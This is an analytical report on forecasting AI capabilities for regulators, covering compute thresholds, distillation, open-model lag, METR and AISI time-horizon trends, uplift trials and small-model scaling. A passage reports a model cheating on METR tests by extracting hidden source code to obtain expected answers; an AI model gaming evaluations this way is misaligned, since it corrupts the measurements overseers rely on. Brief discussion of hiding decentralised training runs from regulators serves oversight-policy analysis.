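Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of its "teacher" (the stronger model) with about 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to tenfold, and they recommend that regulators account for this when they calculate the compute of the "student".

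This would matter most when the teacher is below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a teacher with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another distils it into a student with 2 × 10^24. Neither has to notify the Commission. With the tenfold correction, the student would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer would have to give notice. The Commission's rules for counting compute have since settled the question mostly in developers' favour. They leave out the teacher's training, and although they count the generation of synthetic data, this takes little compute. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens for its student, this adds about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10^25 for training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens.

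Distillation needs a teacher model, so an earlier, larger training run has normally alerted the regulator. But a company may have trained the teacher for internal research and, on the narrow reading of the AI Act, never had to declare it.

Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos found that it makes a statistically significant difference to a model's general performance, of about 2%, only once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore suggested that the American executive order, since revoked, should count fine-tuning above 15%. The EU's threshold for modified models is higher, at a third of the original training compute. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered.

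All of these limits work better for general ability than for a specific danger. One case in the same paper is Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on mathematics. The fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute and raised the model's mathematics scores considerably. A group that fine-tuned an open model on network intrusion could succeed similarly and stay far below 15%. Compute would then provide a warning only at the original training run, which may have taken place years earlier, when the model had no such skill.

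A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. They estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. With a 76% reduction, an expanded model trained with a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would match one trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The training compute figure also stays the same when someone gives a finished model tools, a memory, and software that lets it plan and act in a loop. *Beyond Training* argues that such an agent's capability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. Pistillo and Villalobos mention this kind of software but don't estimate its effect. A single multiplier for that effect would be hard to justify, because a web browser may add nothing to a model's skill at chemistry but a great deal to its skill at fraud.

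Each correction makes sense separately, but applying both could make the threshold useless as a filter. The small language model in the Commission's guidelines took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If its developer had used distillation and customers could give it enough compute when it answers, a regulator who applied both corrections in full would multiply this figure by 10 and then by 100. The result is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the EU's threshold, so the rule would no longer separate the leading models from a model that fits on a phone.

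A separate limit on post-training avoids some of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. One of them, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. The second limit would stop somebody from putting a strong open model through a large programme of reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't stop a small, narrow fine-tune. The proposals that include a prohibition set it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold disagreement about the right level.

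### Training across many sites

Decentralised training spreads one run over many separate clusters without reducing the total compute. A developer that obeys the law still knows that total and has to report it, but a government can no longer find a dishonest developer by looking for a large data centre.

How serious a problem decentralised training is depends on how small each cluster must be to avoid regulation. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would regulate any cluster with more than 16 H100 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,700 such chips at 35% utilisation, or 230 clusters of 16. In practice it would take more, because chips in different places sit idle while data passes between them. It would be difficult to buy, power and connect that many sites unnoticed. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, 23 clusters would be enough after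 one year, and two or three after two years. Decentralised training is therefore a modest problem at today's efficiency but could become a serious one quite quickly.

Barnett lists several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their permitted size, which would mean inspecting many more owners. Internet providers could look for the traffic that such a run produces, although a competent developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for secret runs. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development altogether, which requires finding every large run. The EU's rule is much less demanding and can do some good even if a few developers escape it.

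### How soon the copies arrive

These methods let other developers catch up quickly. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best models with openly released weights had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. They measured this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score using the same method as Ho and colleagues. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

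Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months.

Epoch AI's data also show how much cheaper the followers can be.

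| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the last four models are roughly level. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of its estimated compute. On these figures, both open models are below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4, which scores 20 points lower, is above it.

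A regulator can still use the first expensive run to prepare for the copies. Tarn's notice in month 14 comes 16 months before it releases its model in month 30. If open models follow four months after that release, the notice comes 20 months before anyone can download a comparable model. If they follow eight months after, it comes 24 months before. A safeguard that takes two years to build, such as better defences for ordinary company networks, would be ready in month 38 if work starts at the notice. That is too late for Tarn's model, but with an eight-month lag it could be in time for the copies, which nobody can recall once they are released.

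The regulator can learn from the compute figure only that a capable model is coming. To find out what the copies will be able to do, somebody has to test Tarn's model for the dangerous ability soon after training and share the result. An average lag in general ability is also a weak guide to any particular skill. Open models might take a year to match Tarn's at network intrusion, or a small group might do it sooner by fine-tuning one for that purpose, with no large training run for the regulator to notice.

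## How well do benchmark trends and expert forecasts anticipate new capabilities?

To predict whether Tarn's next model will be able to break into company networks, a regulator can look at what recent models have managed and extend the trend, or ask people who study AI progress what they expect. Since 2024, forecasts from both methods have mostly been right about the direction of progress, but they have often predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did, in some cases by a year or more.

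### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a forecast, a forecaster fits a growth rate to past scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), assumes that this rate will continue, and reads off the date at which the score meets a threshold. If the score doubles every D days, the wait is

wait = D × log2(threshold ÷ current score).

The best-known trend of this kind is the growth in METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, and a regulator wants to be ready for one of 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The horizon has to grow 8.3-fold, which takes 3.06 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend starts.

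| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Wait from 12 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

The slowest forecast is 11 months longer than the fastest, and the two differ only in how many older models the forecaster includes. If work started today, a safeguard that takes nine months to develop would be ready just about in time at the fastest rate, but one that takes two years would be late at all three rates.

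The starting value is uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is 4.3 times the bottom, or about two doublings. This shifts the forecast date by six months at the fastest doubling rate and by more than a year at the slowest.

Extending the trend also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. These findings are a good reason to use an exponential curve, but they can't rule out a change of pace, and the three doubling times suggest that the pace has already changed.

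### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people need two hours and eight hours, for example, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating its chance of success (p) to the human time (t). One way to write the curve is

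p = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^k).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model has a 20% chance of success on a 48-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each project, and somebody who already knew the code would be quicker, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a day and a half of an employee's work. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed at another third.

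The curve can locate the 50% point only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon lies beyond the hardest tasks, and one faulty task can change the estimate a lot. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. A regulator who had set a threshold of 100 hours couldn't have used the suite to tell whether a model had crossed it.

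In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the human task times might make the leading models' 50% horizons about 30% too long, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. At the fastest rate of growth, a 30% error equals about six weeks of progress. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after it had published the three doubling times.

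The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new suite is better, and it is probably right, but a law tied to the old estimates would have needed rewriting.

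Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

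### How well have the trends held?

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Extending that trend to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, gives about 10 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's result was about four times that, a level the old trend would have reached in autumn 2027. The comparison is rough because METR has changed the tasks since then. The paper had noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024, so a careful reader would have considered a faster rate too.

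Forecasts of hacking ability have gone out of date even sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method on short, self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, but measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

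These revisions change when a regulator would expect a capability to arrive. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which a forecaster starting from this model would have expected around the start of 2029 at the November rate, or in September 2027 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

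AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows only that the results for past models were consistent with one another. The check couldn't reveal that the next two models would break the pattern, and AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

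ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI agent placed in simple games without instructions can work out the rules and the goal, as human testers nearly always can. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was about 0.5% in March 2026. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A forecaster who saw only the near-zero scores in March had no growth rate to extrapolate. Evaluators had the same problem when small models were guessing at the GPQA science questions.

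Astra also scored 99.9% on the same test with a different setup. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that the foundation can compare models from different companies fairly. The other setup keeps it. With a 90% threshold, the same model would have been above or below the line depending on which setup was used.

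Combined scores have been much steadier. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the trend implied about 165 for September 2026, and Astra scored 167. This fits Owen's finding that average scores are easier to predict than individual ones. But Epoch AI also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, a forecaster starting from GPT-5's 150 would have expected about 159 for September 2026.

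### What outsiders see late

Public trends include only the models that evaluators can test, and developers have better ones in-house. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to data on its unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9-fold on the company's own combined index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty.

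Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, shortly before. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A regulator who relies on public scores may therefore see an index that stays close to its trend for months after the developer has noticed an acceleration in its internal models.

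However, outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was.

### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

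Forecasters can consider factors that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage. Most of their published forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human work, because that is what people have asked them about.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers expected full automation of labour in 2116. Full automation also depends on employers adopting the technology, but a 69-year gap suggests that many of the answers were little more than impressions. Wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, according to the RAND report.

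The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and compares them with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey from April and May. It used a demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median forecast for its arrival was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

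Nobody can yet show that a date of 2050 is wrong. But FRI said in another report on the panel in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters' date is only three years earlier, so general forecasting skill made little difference to the answer.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, combines its users' answers into a single date. RAND reports that estimates for general AI based on criteria like Metaculus's have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Recently, though, some dates have moved later. The date for "weakly general" AI had slipped to August 2028 by late July 2026, while test scores were rising fast. To count as weakly general, one system has to pass several named tests, including a form of the Turing test, so the later date may partly reflect doubts about whether anyone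 will run those tests and doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters expect slower progress.

METR's report on Anthropic caused forecasters to revise their predictions more sharply in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as now expecting an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI, in 2027. Earlier forecasts were low even among people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

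Revisions this large are a reason for caution about the new dates as well as the old ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He notes that with exponential growth, small changes in the rate of acceleration can produce very different dates. Most of the forecasters were also reacting to the same report, whose main evidence they couldn't see, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

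More fundamentally, regulators need forecasts of specific capabilities rather than of AGI. A panel could forecast, if asked, whether a model will be able to break into a company network in the next two years. RAND notes that the field still has few forecasts whose outcomes are known, so it is hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Short-term questions about specific skills would help with this too, because their outcomes are known within months.

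RAND also recommends agreeing in advance on events that should make planners revise their assumptions, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own. If METR's time horizon was a working week in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around the end of the year. But METR measures this horizon at a 50% success rate on tidy tasks, and most companies would not consider a project complete by that standard.

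### Why a good trend can miss a dangerous skill

A benchmark trend covers only the kinds of task in the benchmark. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that models' time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. A model with a 12-hour horizon for software might manage only 7 to 18 minutes on screen-based tasks. If both horizons double every 89 days, screen use is 16 to 19 months behind software. Conversely, a regulator who relies on the general trend would be warned too late about a skill at which models do unusually well.

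METR's November update found a similar gap for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Benchmark designers need the same kind of task, so the skills that improve fastest also have the best trend lines. Finding a software flaw is close to this kind of task, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but it is harder for a computer to check how well a model chooses which company to attack or stays unnoticed for a month.

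Benchmarks also stop tracking progress once the best models all score near the maximum. RAND says that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the building of working exploits. If the next model is twice as good at writing exploits, it will also score 100%, so the scores will show no progress even though the capability has grown.

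AISI keeps its measurements comparable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But an attacker has no such limit, so the published trend understates what the models can do. AISI therefore also tests models on two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that take much longer to attack, and allows up to 100 million tokens. An early version of Mythos Preview could not complete one range, "Cooling Tower", but a newer version did so in three of ten attempts, an improvement that a plot of progress by model name would not show.

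Even a hard, unsaturated test does not measure harm itself. AISI's ranges, for example, have no active defenders and start with the attacker already inside. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks also exaggerate how useful models are in ordinary work. He compares benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

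Naam's data seriously challenge the use of time horizons as forecasts of job automation. They matter less for cyberattacks, because an intruder can keep trying after a failure. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts say the field still has to build frameworks that connect AI capabilities to actual cybersecurity outcomes.

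### Predicting human trials from test scores

For biological weapons, the closest safe measure of harm is a trial in which some people work with an AI model and others without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift as

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI.

A value of 1 means the model made no difference. The people without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, because otherwise the model's measured effect would include help that anyone can get online.

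These trials can take months, and developers release new models more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting the uplift from benchmarks, which are cheap to run. Researchers would use past trials to fit a formula that relates uplift to the models' benchmark scores, then apply it to each new model. Evaluators would run another human trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passes a set level. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing different benchmarks for each danger, such as biology exams for weapons and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks.

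As an invented example, suppose the formula for biology is

U = 0.4 + 0.02 × exam score + 0.01 × instruction score,

where the second test measures how well a model follows instructions. A model that scores 75 and 80 has a predicted uplift of 0.4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.7. If the agreed level is 2.5, evaluators start a human trial. The calculation takes minutes once the scores are in, so they could repeat it for every new version.

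There is some evidence that such a formula could work. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's trials, in which stronger models generally gave more uplift. When people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, the uplift was 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 with Opus 4, though only the last was statistically significant. But uplift doesn't rise in proportion to capability. METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 was about three times that for Opus 4, whereas the uplift in a task about reconstructing a virus rose only from 1.82 to 1.97.

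The data are far too limited to fit a reliable formula. The paper's list of public trials contains nine numerical results, from different tasks and scoring methods, and most of the trials have no published sample size or had only a few participants per group. Results also vary between similar trials. An earlier Anthropic trial with Sonnet 3.7 found a statistically significant uplift of 2.1 for acquisition plans, while a later trial of the same model on the same kind of task found 1.5. With that much variation, a formula fitted to nine such results will mostly reproduce their noise.

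Other measures of success give different numbers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. Someone has to decide whether this figure and the 1.97 for virus reconstruction measure the same danger before combining them in one formula.

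Saturation would be a problem here too. In the invented formula, a model with perfect scores on both tests gets a predicted uplift of 3.4, so the formula could never predict a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. It also can't represent the case they consider most alarming, in which people without AI fail completely, because the denominator is then zero and the ratio is infinite. They sensibly treat this case as a separate warning flag, but the formula would have no past cases from which to predict it.

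The substitute tasks used in the trials add another source of error. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. This standard is normal in behavioural research, but it could leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, even before anyone tries to predict the trial's result from a benchmark.

The proposal is still useful for deciding which models need a human trial first, and a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary trial. A planned model has no scores, so to get notice before training, a regulator would have to forecast the scores and then use them to forecast the uplift. Owen's forecasts for single tasks were off by 18 points on average, and an error that large in the exam score alone would shift the predicted uplift by 0.36. A developer could avoid forecasting the scores by testing a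 smaller or unfinished version of the model.

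## Can small models and unfinished training runs reveal a coming capability?

While the engineers at Tarn, the fictional AI company, plan their next model, they can train much smaller ones by the same method and extrapolate the results to the planned size. Once the training run has started, they can examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, to forecast what the finished one will do. They could therefore get a warning from small models around month 14, but not from checkpoints until after month 20.

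### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained a series of smaller models, fitted a scaling law to their loss on some of its own code, and extended the curve to GPT-4. Each smaller model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results from it.

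It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, the test of short computer programs, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The curve was

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. As an invented example, suppose the smallest model typically succeeds in 2% of attempts. Then −ln(0.02) is 3.9, and if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this by 0.7, the pass rate rises to 6.5%, then 15%, and reaches 26% with a thousand times the compute.

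A forecaster can use small models to predict a larger model's capability only if the small models occasionally succeed at the task. When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance, it left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. A dangerous skill that small models lack completely would be more like the 15 problems OpenAI left out.

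Performance on other tasks has scaled less regularly than on coding. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

### When is a small model a good guide?

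Some small-scale forecasts fail because the small models are badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. Such a search is feasible, since a thousand runs at 34 million parameters use about as much compute as one run at a billion.

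Even their well-tuned forecasts became unreliable when extended much beyond a tenfold increase in size, because small errors near the observed data grew into large differences in the estimated lowest loss a model could reach. According to Lourie and colleagues, loss is a good guide to ability only among models trained on the same data. A developer that has already tested a model with a loss of 1.8 can use the results to judge what another model with that loss and the same training data can do, but a record-breaking run has no earlier model to compare with.

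Chance also affects whether a small model shows a capability, because every training run starts from random weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a model with half a billion parameters, gave its last layers new random values 80 times, and retrained each version on text that included questions from the MMLU exam. The scores formed two clusters. Some versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Every version of a model three times as large scored around 25% or higher.

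A developer who trains one small model may miss an ability that others of the same size would have. If 30% of runs acquire the ability, there is a 70% chance that a single run won't, but only a 17% chance that none of five will. In toy tasks such as adding long numbers, Zhao and colleagues found that a few models succeeded at sizes well below those at which most did. Training many small models could reveal an ability earlier than the usual practice of training one at each size.

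### Fine-tuning as a way to look ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities at which the available models still score no better than chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more data is used, the weaker those models can be. The researchers measured this shift with different amounts of data and extrapolated to estimate how strong a model must be for the ability to appear without fine-tuning.

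They took six to nine checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on random subsets of a task's training data. For a given amount of data, the score stays flat until the loss from pre-training falls below some value E, and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0).

The turning point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = c + k × (ln D)^m.

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Suppose c is 1.85, k is 0.01 and m is 1.5. The ability then appears once the loss falls below 2.10 with 5,000 examples, or below 2.00 with 500. An ordinary test includes only a few examples in the prompt, and with five, the formula gives a threshold of 1.87. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first two turning points and predict the third.

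Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on four tasks against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The last column of the table converts the forecasts' lead in compute into time, assuming the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year.

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3× | 11 months |
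| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9× | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.064 | 2.3× | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9× | 5 months |

A forecast counted as successful if its error was below 0.1, which is a generous margin. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier for loss, lowering the loss by 0.1 near 10^22 FLOP takes about five times as much compute, which is more than the longest lead in the table. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than predicted, so a warning based on that forecast would have come late.

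The forecasts were also fragile. Snell and colleagues repeated them with parts of the data removed, in 18 variations for each task, and 26 of the 72 results fell outside the margin. For CommonsenseQA, they had drawn two random samples of each size, and someone making a real forecast wouldn't have known which to trust. Using only the second gave an error of 0.035, but using only the first gave 1.557, and the 90% uncertainty range for that forecast didn't include the right answer.

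One forecast concerned APPS, a difficult programming test. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, almost never solved its problems. The method predicted that models would start to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

A lead of two to four times is much shorter than the thousandfold lead for GPT-4's coding score, though the small models in the GPT-4 forecast could already solve some of the problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still cites the fourfold figure. To apply the method to network intrusion, Tarn would need a training set of intrusions and small models that specialise in them, and building those models is itself a risk. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning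 works as well for agents that have to combine many skills.

### Circuits that form before the behaviour

Testing checkpoints often gives little warning of a new ability, because the score may stay near zero until the ability appears. Researchers therefore look inside the model for a precursor, a structure that the ability depends on and that forms before it.

The standard example is copying. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", a model that can copy predicts C. Copying relies on two kinds of attention head, the components that carry information from one token to another. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses these marks to find the token that followed the earlier passage. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The model's ability to use earlier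 text improved sharply in the same period, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some smaller models never did, and models of the same size learned it at different times. Copying attention patterns from a checkpoint that had an ability into the previous checkpoint, which lacked it, recovered most of the performance, so the missing patterns had been holding the model back. The patterns formed at about the same time as the ability, so observing them would give almost no warning.

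A few structures do form before the capability shows up in test scores. In small networks trained on a simple kind of arithmetic, the circuit that solves unseen problems grows gradually during a long period when test scores barely change. But Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished circuit and then search the saved checkpoints for its beginnings, which is much easier than recognising them during training.

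### Howe's test of an early alarm

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether a precursor could predict the arrival of copying in new training runs. The single-author preprint used one graphics card and covers a known mechanism in toy models.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of training. Models with earlier alarms almost always learned to copy earlier (the rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 means an identical order).

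An alarm based on training loss ordered the runs equally well, even though loss curves are thought to hide such changes. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability had arrived, so it was in effect detecting the change as it happened.

Howe then used 15 of the runs to set an interval around each forecast and tested the intervals on the other 15. The intervals were 300 steps wide and were meant to contain the true time in 90% of cases, and they contained it in all 15. With so few runs, this result would not be very surprising even if the true rate were only 82%.

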